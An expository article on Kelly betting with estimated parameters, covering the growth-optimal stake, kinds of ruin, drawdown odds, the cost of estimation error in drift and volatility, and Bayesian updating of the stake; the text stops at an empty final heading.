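# Kelly betting with estimated parameters: estimation error, sudden falls and ruin

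## Betting a fraction of wealth when the odds are known

Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor offered a repeated favourable bet stakes the fraction of current wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) while studying a gambler who learns the results of ball games over a noisy private wire. Economists also call it the growth-optimal or geometric-mean strategy, and the idea of valuing money by its logarithm goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), Thorp recalls that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced him to Kelly's paper in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out the mathematics of card counting. Thorp used the rule in blackjack and later ran an investment partnership on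 it for more than 28 years.

The Kelly rule takes the odds as an input. A gambler with a biased coin might know them, but an investor has to estimate them, which causes much of the trouble with Kelly betting. We can judge an error in the odds only by comparing the resulting stake with the correct one, so it helps to begin with a bettor who knows the odds exactly.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

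Suppose a bettor can stake any amount on heads, as many times as he likes, with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The bet pays even money, so he gains the amount he staked if the coin lands heads and loses it otherwise.

A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should stake everything on every toss. Each unit staked returns 1.20 on average, so staking everything multiplies his expected wealth by 1.2 per toss, more than any smaller stake would. After ten tosses, his expected wealth is 6.2 times his starting wealth. But he actually ends with 1,024 times his starting wealth if all ten tosses are heads, which has a probability of 0.6%, and with nothing otherwise. Kelly dismissed this policy as little comfort, since anyone who kept it up indefinitely would go broke with probability one.

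A tiny stake avoids that fate and earns almost nothing. So consider a fixed fraction f of current wealth, somewhere between zero and one. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n tosses with W wins and L losses, the bettor has

starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L,

whatever order the wins and losses came in. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the average growth per toss:

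(W/n) log(1 + f) + (L/n) log(1 − f).

The logarithm earns its place here for a mechanical reason. Wealth compounds by multiplication, and logs turn multiplication into addition, so each toss adds one term to log wealth. The terms are independent and have the same distribution, because the bettor always stakes the same fraction. That is the setting in which the law of large numbers applies: the average of many independent draws settles down to its expected value. The share of wins W/n tends to 0.6, and the growth rate tends to

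g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), or f = 0.2. The Kelly fraction, written f*, is therefore 20% of current wealth. For any even-money bet with winning probability p and losing probability q, f* = p − q. If a win pays b for each unit staked, f* = (bp − q)/b. At 20% the growth rate is 0.0201 per toss, so wealth typically rises by about 2% a toss and doubles in about 34 tosses.

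Other stakes soon tend to leave the bettor with less money. The median number of wins in 100 tosses is 60, and the middle column below gives the bettor's wealth in that case.

| Stake on each toss | Median wealth after 100 tosses (start = 1) | Expected wealth after 100 tosses (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 0.033 | 13,800 |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million |

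Expected wealth, in the right-hand column, keeps rising with the stake, while the middle column peaks at a stake of 20% and then falls sharply. They differ because a few extremely lucky runs produce nearly all of the expected wealth at high stakes, and a bettor who gets only one run will almost certainly not have one of those. For this coin, the growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. A bettor who keeps staking more than that sees his wealth shrink towards zero, even though the coin favours him at every toss.

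All this depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. His gains then add up instead of multiplying, the law of large numbers applies to the money itself, and he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

### The growth curve of a risky asset

An investment has many possible outcomes, and its owner can change the size of the position at any moment. The standard model describes the asset by its excess drift μ, the average yearly return above the interest rate, and its volatility σ, the yearly standard deviation of its returns. The bettor keeps a fraction f of his wealth in the asset and the rest in cash at the interest rate, trading continually to keep f constant as the price moves.

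Thorp gets from the coin to this case by chopping time into short steps. Over a step of length Δt, let the asset's excess return be either μΔt + σ√Δt or μΔt − σ√Δt, with equal probability. Measured against cash, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor 1 + x, where x is f times that return. For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. The expected value of x is fμΔt. The expected value of x² is f²σ²Δt, plus a remainder that shrinks so fast with the step that it drops out in the limit. Adding up the steps in a year gives the growth rate above the interest rate:

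growth = fμ − f²σ²/2.

The first term, the reward for exposure, rises in proportion to f, while the second, the drag from volatility, rises with the square of f. Compounding causes the drag. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves a bettor down 1%, and doubling both swings to 20% quadruples the net loss to 4%.

The slope of the curve is μ − fσ², so growth peaks at

f* = μ/σ²,

where it equals μ²/2σ². The curve is an exact parabola. It starts from zero at f = 0, peaks at f*, and returns to zero at 2f*. At k times the Kelly fraction, the bettor gets k(2 − k) of the best growth rate, so half the Kelly stake earns three quarters of it. One and a half times the Kelly stake also earns three quarters.

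An excess drift of 5% and a volatility of 16% are round figures of the sort people use for a broad stock index. They give f* = 0.05/0.0256, or about 1.95, and a best growth rate of about 4.9% a year above the interest rate.

A fraction f above 1 means that the bettor borrows. Leverage, the position in the risky asset divided by the bettor's own wealth, equals f. To keep it constant, a leveraged Kelly bettor has to sell after the price falls and borrow to buy more after it rises. For example, at f = 1.95, a bettor with 100 of his own money borrows 95 and holds 195 of the asset. If the price then falls by 1%, the position is worth about 193 and his own wealth is about 98, so his leverage rises to about 1.97. He has to sell about 1.9 of the asset to bring it back to 1.95.

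At leverage 1, with no borrowing, growth is 3.7% a year. Raising leverage from 1 to 1.95 nearly doubles the volatility of wealth and adds a little over one percentage point of growth. At leverage 3.9, growth is zero, so the bettor does no better than cash in the long run, despite a volatility of 62% a year.

The interest rate in these formulas is the rate the bettor pays to borrow. Thorp assumed an expected return of 11% and a volatility of 15% for the S&P 500 share index, with interest at 6%, which gives a Kelly fraction of 2.22. When he raised the borrowing rate to 8%, the fraction fell by two fifths, to 1.33.

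Peters and Adamou (2017), in *Leverage efficiency*, obtain the same optimum and emphasize which average the bettor uses. The average wealth of many parallel bettors grows at fμ above the interest rate, so by that measure more leverage is always better. Over the long run, a single bettor's wealth grows at only fμ − f²σ²/2 above the interest rate. In continuous time, as in the coin table, a bettor who mistakes the first rate for the second will borrow too much, and if he keeps raising his leverage, his long-run growth will turn negative.

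### Why people adopt the rule, and what Samuelson had against it

Kelly argued for the rule by comparing two gamblers who play the same endless game, one staking f* and the other a different fixed fraction. With probability one, the first eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), extended this to rivals who can vary their stakes. If a rival's strategy does not come close to the log-maximising one in the long run, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's tends to zero. Breiman also showed that no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a wealth target, in the limit as the target grows large.

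These results describe the long run, which can be very long. Thorp compared stakes of 2% and 1% on a coin won with probability 0.51, for which 2% is the Kelly stake. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor's expected lead is only half a standard deviation, so the chance of being ahead is about 69%. By Thorp's formulas, a bettor on the asset above, with μ = 5% and σ = 16%, needs about 41 years at the full Kelly stake to have an 84% chance of being ahead of cash, and about 18 years at half that stake.

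The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the step from "will almost surely end up richer" to "ought to bet this way". In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, Samuelson (2011) denied that a long enough sequence of bets makes the log-maximising strategy right, or even nearly right, for people whose utility is not the log of wealth. Utility here means the value a person puts on each level of final wealth, and the person tries to maximise its expectation.

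Suppose a bettor on the coin values wealth at its square root, which makes him less averse to risk than a log bettor. His expected utility after n tosses is a product of n identical factors, each equal to 0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f). The best stake for one toss is therefore also the best for a thousand. It is 38.5% of his wealth, and it does not move towards the Kelly bettor's 20% as the game gets longer. His median wealth after 100 tosses is only 1.11 times his starting wealth, against 7.5 times for the Kelly bettor, but the stake still maximizes his expected utility because he places such a high value on the rare, enormous wins. A more cautious bettor, with utility −1/wealth, stakes 10.1%, which is nearly half the Kelly fraction. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, note that this bettor stakes exactly half Kelly in the continuous model, where asset prices follow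 a lognormal distribution.

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011, reprinted from 1979), Samuelson granted that a bettor who maximises the mean log of wealth will finish richer than he does "with odds that go to one". He replied that he had his own tastes for risk and was betting to satisfy those. In *The backward art of investing money*, he restricted the rule to people whose utility is the log of wealth.

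This seems right, and the rule's defenders have mostly accepted it. Ziemba, who has spent much of his career promoting Kelly methods, writes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016) that there is no controversy about this objection. Kelly had anticipated part of it when he wrote that, if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune.

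Attempts to justify the rule without appealing to utility have had little success. One argument is that because nearly all long runs contain close to 60% heads, the bettor may as well plan for exactly 60%. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* replies that although the share of heads converges, the number of heads does not. A few more or fewer heads than expected still change final wealth several times over, and a bettor may care about that. The essay also objects that Peters's argument from time averages chooses what to average in a way that is suspiciously close to taking a logarithm, without giving a reason for the choice. It still accepts Kelly as a decent rule of thumb because people's utility for money does look roughly logarithmic.

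A bettor's taste for risk does not change the growth curve. Someone with a strong taste for risk may knowingly bet more than f*, the fraction at the curve's peak. Someone who wants to maximize growth, or who is more cautious than that, has no reason to do so, because each increase beyond f* lowers growth and adds risk.

### Four things people call ruin

Arguments about whether Kelly bettors can be ruined often go wrong because the word covers several different events.

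Bankruptcy means that wealth reaches zero or less at some finite date. A gambler who stakes everything on each toss of the 60% coin goes bankrupt at his first loss, which takes two and a half tosses on average. A bettor who stakes only part of his own money each time never goes bankrupt if he can divide it finely enough, because each loss leaves him with something. Borrowing can remove that protection. Ziemba points out that a leveraged bettor can lose much more than his initial wealth. In the continuous model, even high leverage does not lead to bankruptcy because the bettor sells steadily as the price falls, but this depends on the price never jumping.

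In asymptotic ruin, which is slower, wealth tends to zero but need not reach it. This happens to a bettor who stakes half their wealth on each toss of the same coin. The growth rate is −0.034 per toss, so a starting fortune of 1,000 typically shrinks to 33 after 100 tosses and to about 1 after 200, but never to zero. Thorp uses "ruin" in this sense, having observed that someone who stakes a fixed fraction below one cannot be ruined in the gambler's usual sense. A casino's minimum bet would eventually turn asymptotic ruin into the usual kind, because the bettor would have too little left to place a bet.

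A drawdown is the fall of wealth from its highest level so far, as a share of that level. It can be very deep even for a bettor who bets correctly and has strongly positive long-run growth. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake and a chance of winning between 19% and 57%. The sequence was run 1,000 times at full Kelly stakes, with a starting wealth of 1,000 each time. Median final wealth was 17,269, and 166 runs ended above 100,000. The worst run ended at 18, a loss of more than 98% on favourable bets with known odds and no borrowing, although the bettor was neither bankrupt nor on a path to zero. At half the Kelly stake, the worst run ended at 145 and the median was 8,043.

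A bettor vanishes if his share of the total wealth of all bettors tends to zero, which can happen even while he grows richer. Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth and bet on the same 1,000 tosses, one staking 10% of his wealth each time and the other 20%. If 600 tosses come up heads, the first multiplies his money by 3.4 million and the second by 556 million. The first now has 0.6% of their joint wealth, and his share keeps shrinking as they continue to bet. Breiman proved that this happens to every strategy that stays away from the log-optimal one. A bettor can also lose almost all his money without vanishing. If both bettors stake 50% on the same tosses, each always has half of their joint wealth, even as that wealth tends to zero.

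So a theorem that rules out one of these events may not rule out the others. For example, a proof that a Kelly bettor will not vanish gives no limit on how far his wealth may fall along the way.

### The chance of falling to a given share of starting wealth

For the continuous model there is a simple formula for how likely a bad fall is. Let a bettor hold k times the Kelly fraction, with k below 2, and let x be a share of starting wealth, such as one half. The chance that his wealth ever falls to that share is

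x^(2/k − 1).

Thorp states the result for an interest rate of zero. With a positive rate, it holds for wealth measured against cash, so "falling to half" means having half of what the same money would have grown to in the bank.

In this model, log wealth follows a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with steady drift g and yearly variance v. If g is positive, the chance that log wealth ever falls by d from its starting value is e^(−2gd/v). A fall to a share x of starting wealth means d = log(1/x), so the chance is x^(2g/v). At k times Kelly, g is k(2 − k)μ²/2σ² and v is k²μ²/σ², so 2g/v = (2 − k)/k = 2/k − 1. The asset's drift μ and volatility σ cancel. A Kelly bettor therefore has the same chance of ever losing half their money in a good market as in a mediocre one, because they take a correspondingly larger position in the good market.

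At full Kelly (k = 1), the exponent is 1, so wealth has a 50% chance of ever falling to half its starting value and a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth. At half Kelly, the exponent is 3, and the chance of falling to half is (1/2)³ = 12.5%. The table lists these chances with the leverage and growth for the asset with μ = 5% and σ = 16%.

| Multiple of Kelly (k) | Leverage | Yearly growth above interest | Chance of ever falling to 1/2 | Chance of ever falling to 1/10 |
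|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.49 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1/2 | 0.98 | 3.7% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 4.9% | 50% | 10% |
| 3/2 | 2.93 | 3.7% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 3.91 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The rows for half Kelly and one and a half times Kelly have the same growth rate, but the half Kelly bettor has a one in eight chance of ever being down by half, while the other bettor's chance is nearly four in five. This difference in risk is the main reason practitioners tend to bet less than full Kelly. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred something near half Kelly, giving up a quarter of their growth. A related formula of his gives a full Kelly bettor a 2/3 probability of doubling his money before halving it, and a half Kelly bettor a probability of 8/9.

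The formula covers falls from starting wealth. Drawdowns, which are measured from the latest peak, are more of a concern because each new high is in effect a new starting point, from which a half Kelly bettor again has a one in eight chance of losing half. Over an unlimited horizon he keeps setting new highs, so one of them will eventually precede a 50% fall. Smaller stakes make such falls rarer but can't rule them out.

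As k rises towards 2, the exponent falls to zero, and any share x raised to the power zero is 1. At twice the Kelly fraction, a fall to half, a tenth or a thousandth of starting wealth is therefore certain to happen eventually. Growth is zero there, so log wealth has no drift and eventually reaches every level, however high or low. Beyond k = 2, the drift is negative and asymptotic ruin follows. A bettor can reach k = 2 unintentionally if he believes the excess drift is 10% when it is really 5% and stakes what he takes to be the full Kelly fraction.

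## Estimating drift and volatility, and what errors in them cost

An investor can easily mistake an excess drift of 5% for one of 10%. If he estimates the drift of the last section's asset (μ = 5%, σ = 16%) from ten years of prices, he will get 10% or more about one time in six. The same prices will almost certainly give him the volatility to within half a percentage point, provided it stayed constant. The Kelly formula uses both estimates, but most of the damage comes from errors in the drift.

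### What a price record reveals

*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) explains the difference in an appendix. Suppose drift and volatility are constant and the bettor has T years of prices. He estimates the yearly log return by adding up the log returns and dividing by T. Each log return is the difference between two successive log prices, so every price in the middle cancels, and the estimate is the last log price minus the first, divided by T. Daily or hourly prices therefore don't improve it. Adding σ²/2 turns it into an estimate of drift, because compounding makes the expected yearly log return σ²/2 lower than the drift.

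The change in log price over T years has a variance of σ²T. Dividing the change by T gives an estimate with a variance of σ²/T, so its standard error, the typical size of its error, is

σ/√T.

With ten years of data on our asset, the standard error of the estimated drift is 16%/√10, or about 5.1%, which is as large as the drift. The bettor would need 256 years of data to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

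Volatility is much easier to estimate than drift. Each day's squared return is a separate, noisy measurement of the variance, and the average of n such measurements has a relative error of about √(2/n). The bettor doesn't need to know the drift, because over one day it is tiny (0.02% for our asset) compared with the usual move of 1%. Ten years contain about 2,520 trading days, which gives a relative error of 2.8% in the variance and 1.4% in the volatility. The volatility estimate is therefore 16%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Merton calculated that using yearly data would make the error in the variance about 19 times as large as it is with daily data from the same years.

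In theory, then, a bettor could find the volatility exactly by checking prices often enough, but in practice the improvement stops well before that because prices come from trades, which happen at irregular times. If a share last trades at 3 pm, its closing price leaves out the final hour's news. The effect is worse for an index, where many shares have stale prices at the close, so some of today's news shows up in tomorrow's return and the daily swings look too small. For daily returns on the New York Stock Exchange index from 1962 to 1978, Merton estimated that the raw sum of squares captured only 59% of the true variance. A Kelly bettor who used the raw figure would have staked 1.7 times the correct amount.

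### Volatility that changes

The larger problem is that volatility changes over time. Merton put the yearly volatility of the New York index at 27.9% for 1926–46 and 13.8% for 1946–78. His four-year averages were about 46% for 1930–34 and 11% for 1962–66. At a constant excess drift of 5%, the Kelly fraction would have been 0.24 in 1930–34 and 3.9 in 1962–66.

A long record averages over calm and wild periods, and so may describe neither. A short record reflects changes sooner but contains fewer returns, and a month of daily data gives an estimate of the variance with a relative error of about 30%. Neither helps with a change that has not happened yet. The variance in 1930–34 was 4.7 times that of 1926–30, so a bettor who sized his position using data from the late 1920s would have held 4.7 times the Kelly fraction in the early 1930s, even if he was right about the drift.

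Even a bettor who knows the current volatility has to decide whether the drift has changed with it. Merton compared three models of the market, in which the expected excess return is proportional to the variance, proportional to the volatility, or constant. If volatility doubles, a Kelly bettor should leave his stake unchanged under the first model, halve it under the second and quarter it under the third. Merton thought realised returns were so noisy that even 52 years of data would probably not be enough to reject any of the models.

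Changes in volatility are easier to track than changes in drift. Johannes, Polson and Stroud (2002) tested portfolio rules on the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2000, using only the data available when each portfolio was formed. They found that a rule that responded to volatility alone beat rules that tried to time the market by forecasting returns, and they attributed the poor results of market timing to uncertainty in estimating expected returns.

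### Fifty-two years of Kelly fractions

The first of Merton's models has a use that he did not mention. If the excess return is some constant times the variance, then that constant is the excess drift divided by the variance, which is the Kelly fraction. Merton interpreted it as a measure of investors' aversion to risk. But his estimates of it, made without any restriction on its sign, are also the stakes that a plug-in bettor would have calculated for the New York index. (A plug-in bettor puts sample estimates into the Kelly formula as if they were the true values.)

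| Length of each record, 1926–78 | Estimated Kelly fraction |
|---|---|
| 52 years | 1.89 |
| 26 years | 1.51, 3.16 |
| 13 years | 0.63, 5.11, 7.58, 0.38 |
| 4 years | from −2.21 to 12.65 |
| 1 year | from −9.50 to 26.25 |

Some of this spread may reflect real changes in the market, but sampling error would produce much of it anyway. The standard error of an estimated Kelly fraction is 1/(σ√T), or 3.6 for a four-year record at 14% volatility. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of dates. The record from 1962 to 1978 gives a Kelly fraction of 1.59, and leaving out the first three years lowers it to 0.38.

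Merton argued that estimates of the market's expected excess return should not be negative, because risk-averse investors would not hold the market if they expected a negative excess return. He therefore used a prior (a distribution over possible values chosen before looking at the data) that treated all positive values as equally likely. This removed the negative estimates but raised the average four-year estimate from 4.1 to 5.2. Higher estimates lead a Kelly bettor to bet more, which increases the risk of overbetting.

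A longer record helps, but the error can still be large after decades of data. Ziemba and MacLean use figures for US shares from 1926 to 2001: an average return of 10.2%, a volatility of 20.3% and 3.9% on Treasury bills. They get a Kelly fraction of 1.53, but with about 75 years of data its standard error is 0.57, so the true value could easily be 1 or 2. This standard error assumes that the drift was the same in 1930 as in 2000.

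### What a wrong stake costs

Growth above the interest rate is fμ − f²σ²/2. Since μ = f*σ², we can write this as σ²(ff* − f²/2), and at the Kelly fraction it equals σ²f*²/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives the growth lost by staking f instead of f*:

loss = σ²(f − f*)²/2.

The loss in growth rises with the square of the error in leverage, so small errors do little harm. At a volatility of 16%, an error of 0.5 in leverage lowers growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, while an error of 2 lowers it by 5.1 points.

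Now suppose a plug-in bettor knows σ, estimates the drift from T years of data, and keeps the resulting stake from then on. (A Bayesian bettor, who learns while betting, would go on revising it.) His stake is the estimated drift divided by σ², so its error is the error in drift divided by σ². The average squared error in drift is σ²/T, which makes the average squared error in the stake 1/(σ²T). Putting this into the formula above gives

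average loss = (σ²/2) × 1/(σ²T) = 1/(2T).

The average growth lost to error in the drift estimate does not depend on the asset's volatility, because three effects cancel. On a more volatile asset, the drift estimate is less accurate and a given error in leverage reduces growth more, but a given error in drift causes a smaller error in leverage.

With ten years of data, the average loss is 1/20, or 5% a year. If μ = 5% and σ = 16%, a Kelly bettor who knows the drift earns 4.9% a year above the interest rate, so on average the plug-in bettor does slightly worse than cash. The table shows how this changes with the length of the record, for the same μ and σ.

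| Years of data | Standard error of drift | Average growth lost per year | Average growth above interest | Chance of staking over twice Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2% | 10% | −5.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 5% | −0.1% | 16% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 8% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

These figures are averages over all the records the bettor might have drawn, but he gets only one. With ten years of data, half of all bettors lose less than 2.3% a year to estimation error, but one in twenty loses more than 19%. The 16% who stake over twice Kelly face asymptotic ruin if they never revise their stake. Another 16% estimate a negative drift and bet against an asset whose true drift is positive, so their growth is also negative.

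A bettor who holds cash instead of shorting the asset when the estimate is negative does better. With ten years of data, estimation error reduces his growth by an average of 3.8% a year, which leaves him about 1.1% a year ahead of cash. That is still less than a quarter of the gain over cash that the formula predicts.

The plug-in bettor breaks even with cash when 1/(2T) equals the best growth rate, μ²/2σ², that is when

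T = (σ/μ)².

For our asset, the break-even record is 10.2 years, which is also the length at which the standard error of the drift equals the drift. A single share with the same drift and a volatility of 30% needs 36 years of data to break even, longer than many companies have been publicly traded. To keep three quarters of the best growth rate, the bettor needs four times the break-even record, or 41 years for our asset.

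If volatility is constant, errors in estimating it hardly matter compared with errors in the drift. An error of 2.8% in the variance, typical for ten years of daily data, changes the stake by about 2.8% and lowers growth by around 0.004 percentage points a year, less than a thousandth of the average loss from not knowing the drift.

### Too much and too little

The loss formula gives the same loss of growth for overbetting as for underbetting by the same amount, and sampling errors in drift are as likely to be positive as negative. The two kinds of error are therefore equally harmful to growth, but not in other respects.

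Even with 41 years of data, the standard error of our asset's drift is 2.5 points, half the drift itself. So about one plug-in bettor in six will stake less than half the Kelly fraction, and about one in six will stake more than one and a half times it. Staking exactly half the Kelly fraction gives the same growth as staking one and a half times it, but the larger stake raises the yearly volatility of wealth from 16% to 47% and the chance of ever losing half the starting wealth from one in eight to nearly four in five.

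For errors in volatility, even the growth loss is lopsided, because the Kelly formula divides by the square of volatility. A bettor who halves the volatility estimate quadruples the stake. If he believes our asset has a volatility of 8%, he takes leverage of 7.8 and his wealth shrinks by about 39% a year in log terms. If he believes it is 32%, he stakes a quarter of the Kelly fraction and his wealth still grows by 2.1% a year. Any estimate below 11.3% puts him past twice the Kelly fraction.

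This holds if the bettor's estimate of the drift stays the same. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, give an example where overestimating the size of price moves increases the stake. Each round, a share price is multiplied or divided by 1.5 with equal probability, while bonds pay 5%. The Kelly fraction is 0.2. An investor who believes the factor is 3 stakes 0.46, because larger moves also raise the average return when tripling gains more than dividing by three loses. By their growth formula, the correct stake grows by 5.2% a round and the mistaken one by 4.7%, which is less than the 4.9% from bonds. The mistaken stake is about 2.3 times Kelly, which agrees with the rule that growth falls to the interest rate at roughly twice Kelly.

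Misjudging the chance of winning a simple bet can have the same effect. In *Underbetting the Market*, Grant and Johnstone simulated 100,000 runs of 30 even-money bets, with unstaked money earning 5% interest per round. Their bettor believes the chance of winning is 0.6 and stakes the Kelly fraction for that belief, 15.8% of wealth. If he is right, he ends with less than he would have had by holding only bonds in 28% of runs, and with less than his starting wealth in 2.1%. If the true chance is 0.525, those figures rise to 62% and 11.8%.

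At 5% interest, a bet with a winning chance of 0.525 is worth no more than the bonds, so the correct stake is zero. Grant and Johnstone describe this forecast as only slightly wrong, but the error of 7.5 points was the bettor's entire edge. His wealth grows by 3.8% a round when he is wrong and 6.2% when he is right, compared with 5% from bonds, so the error costs him about what being right would have earned him, roughly 1.2 points a round.

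### Several bets at once

A bettor who chooses among many bets stakes the most on the ones that look best, and these tend to be the ones he has overestimated. So even if his errors average zero across all the bets on offer, they may not average zero when weighted by the amount he stakes on each.

*Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) measured how much estimation error reduced growth in simulated races, using a statistical model that estimates each horse's chance of winning from ten characteristics. Across four experiments of 2,500 trials each, with between 2 and 30 horses, a bettor who knew the true probabilities had a total expected log return of 27.5, and one who used the estimates had 18.1, about a third less. The estimates were fairly good, since Metel kept the errors small enough for every characteristic to be statistically significant.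 The proportional loss was larger when the bets were less favourable. In two-horse races, using the estimates reduced growth by 48% when each unit staked on the winner returned 1.1, and by 28% when it returned 1.2.

The 1/(2T) result extends to several assets. If a plug-in bettor knows the volatilities and correlations of N assets but estimates their drifts from T years of data, the average loss of growth is N/(2T). With ten assets and ten years, that is 50% a year. Ten uncorrelated assets, each as good as ours, would offer nearly that much growth. Ten shares that rise and fall together may offer little more growth than one, but the loss is just as large. Kan and Zhou (2007), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derived the expected loss when the investor also has to estimate the variances and covariances, and found that plugging in sample estimates can perform very poorly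 on new data.

The best-known comparison of these errors is Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in the *Journal of Portfolio Management*. They started from inputs that they treated as true, then changed the means, the variances or the covariances (which measure how far two assets move together). For an investor who could not sell short, they compared the best portfolio for the changed inputs with the best portfolio for the true ones. They measured the loss as the difference between the guaranteed sums of cash the investor would accept in place of each portfolio. In a typical case, errors in means caused about 11 times the loss caused by errors of the same relative size in variances, which caused about twice the loss caused by errors in covariances.

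Ziemba and MacLean round this to 20:2:1 and say that the ratio depends on the investor's risk aversion. They put it at about 100:3:1 for an investor with log utility, who is much less cautious than most, and conclude that log investors "must estimate means well if they are to survive".

That ratio doesn't apply to a bettor with one risky asset. For that bettor, overestimating the drift by 10% and underestimating the variance by 10% change the stake by nearly the same amount and reduce growth by similar amounts. Errors in means matter more in a portfolio because a slight change in one asset's mean can move a lot of money into it from others that are nearly as good. With a single asset, errors in drift are the greater danger only because the bettor estimates drift much less accurately than variance.

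Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Equity Optimization Issues V*, object that Chopra and Ziemba changed the inputs by hand instead of repeatedly drawing samples and estimating from them. They also note that the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of assets. A portfolio drawn from 500 shares has 500 means but about 125,000 variances and covariances, which commercial risk models often estimate from only 60 months of returns. The Michauds have an interest in the answer because they sell a rival method of building portfolios, but their arithmetic is right. Errors in covariances may matter as much as errors in means for a fund choosing among hundreds of shares, but drift is still the main source of error for a bettor with one index and a long daily record.

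## The Bayesian Kelly bettor, who learns while betting

A plug-in bettor who never revises his estimate loses growth to the same error every year. A Bayesian bettor starts with a prior distribution over the unknown parameter, updates it as results come in and changes his stake to match. Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, derived the policy that maximises this bettor's expected log wealth. He puts the current mean of his belief into the ordinary Kelly formula, as if it were the true value.

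### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a bettor doesn't know the chance p that a coin lands heads. If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth on heads at even money, his expected log growth on the next toss is p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). This expression is linear in p, so averaging it over his belief about p replaces p with its mean, p̂. The best stake is therefore 2p̂ − 1, however sure or unsure he is of p̂. If 2p̂ − 1 is negative, he bets on tails instead.

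The bettor also doesn't need to think about later tosses when he chooses his stake. Log wealth is a sum with one term per toss, and his stake doesn't affect how the coin lands, so it changes neither what he will learn nor the growth he can achieve on later tosses. Kumon, Takemura and Takeuchi prove this in *Capital process and optimality properties of a Bayesian Skeptic in coin-tossing games* by working backwards from the last toss.

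The most convenient prior for a coin is a beta distribution. Its two parameters, α and β, act like numbers of heads and tails that the bettor has already seen. After h heads in n tosses,

p̂ = (α + h)/(α + β + n).

With α = β = 1, the bettor initially treats every value of p as equally likely. He starts with a wealth of 1, and the table shows his first five tosses.

| Toss | p̂ before the toss | Stake on heads | Result | Wealth afterwards |
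|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | heads | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | heads | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | tails | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 1/5 | heads | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | heads | 1.07 |

After only two heads he stakes half his wealth, and he loses that stake on the third toss. But the same five results in any other order would also have left him with 1.07. Kumon and colleagues show that at even money his wealth after n tosses is 2^n times the probability that his prior assigned to the sequence that occurred. A beta prior assigns the same probability to every ordering of the same results, so their order doesn't affect his final wealth. The formula requires no assumptions about the coin, and would hold even if an opponent chose each result after seeing the stake.

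Starting from such a vague prior leaves the bettor with much less money than if he had known p. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, he ends with 0.91 times his starting wealth, while a bettor who knew that p was 0.6 ends with 7.5 times. If 600 of 1,000 land heads, the multiples are 22 million and 556 million. He is now 26 times poorer than the informed bettor, up from 8 times after 100 tosses, but his growth per toss is much closer to the informed bettor's. *Multistep Bayesian strategy in coin-tossing games* (Takeuchi, Kumon and Takemura, 2008) shows that the gap in log wealth after n tosses grows only in proportion to log n, so the gap per toss shrinks to zero.

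A prior that puts more weight on nearly fair coins reduces the cost. With α = β = 50, as if he had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, he ends with 1.9 times his starting wealth after 60 heads in 100 tosses.

The bettor with α = β = 1 does worst when heads and tails come up equally often. Fifty heads in 100 tosses leave him with 0.12 of his starting wealth.

### An asset of unknown drift

For an asset, suppose the bettor knows the volatility σ and has a normal prior for the excess drift, with mean m and variance c. Let X be the running total of the asset's excess returns, which he gets by adding up each day's return above interest. After t years his belief is still normal, with mean (cX + σ²m)/(σ² + ct). Dividing this by σ² gives the stake:

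f = (cX + σ²m)/(σ²(σ² + ct)).

The mean of the belief is a weighted average of the prior mean m and the average yearly return so far, X/t. The weights are σ²/c years for the prior and t years for the data. With a volatility of 16% and a prior standard deviation of 5%, the prior counts for as much as 10.24 years of data.

Suppose the prior mean is also 5%, so the bettor starts with leverage of 1.95. If the excess return averages 10% a year for ten years, he raises his estimate of the drift to 7.5% and his leverage to 2.9, whereas a plug-in bettor with the same record would use leverage of 3.9. If the excess return averages zero, he lowers his estimate to 2.5% and his leverage to 1.0, while the plug-in bettor holds only cash. In both cases the standard deviation of his belief falls from 5% to 3.6%, because it depends on the length of the record, not the returns.

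### Why the log bettor ignores the horizon

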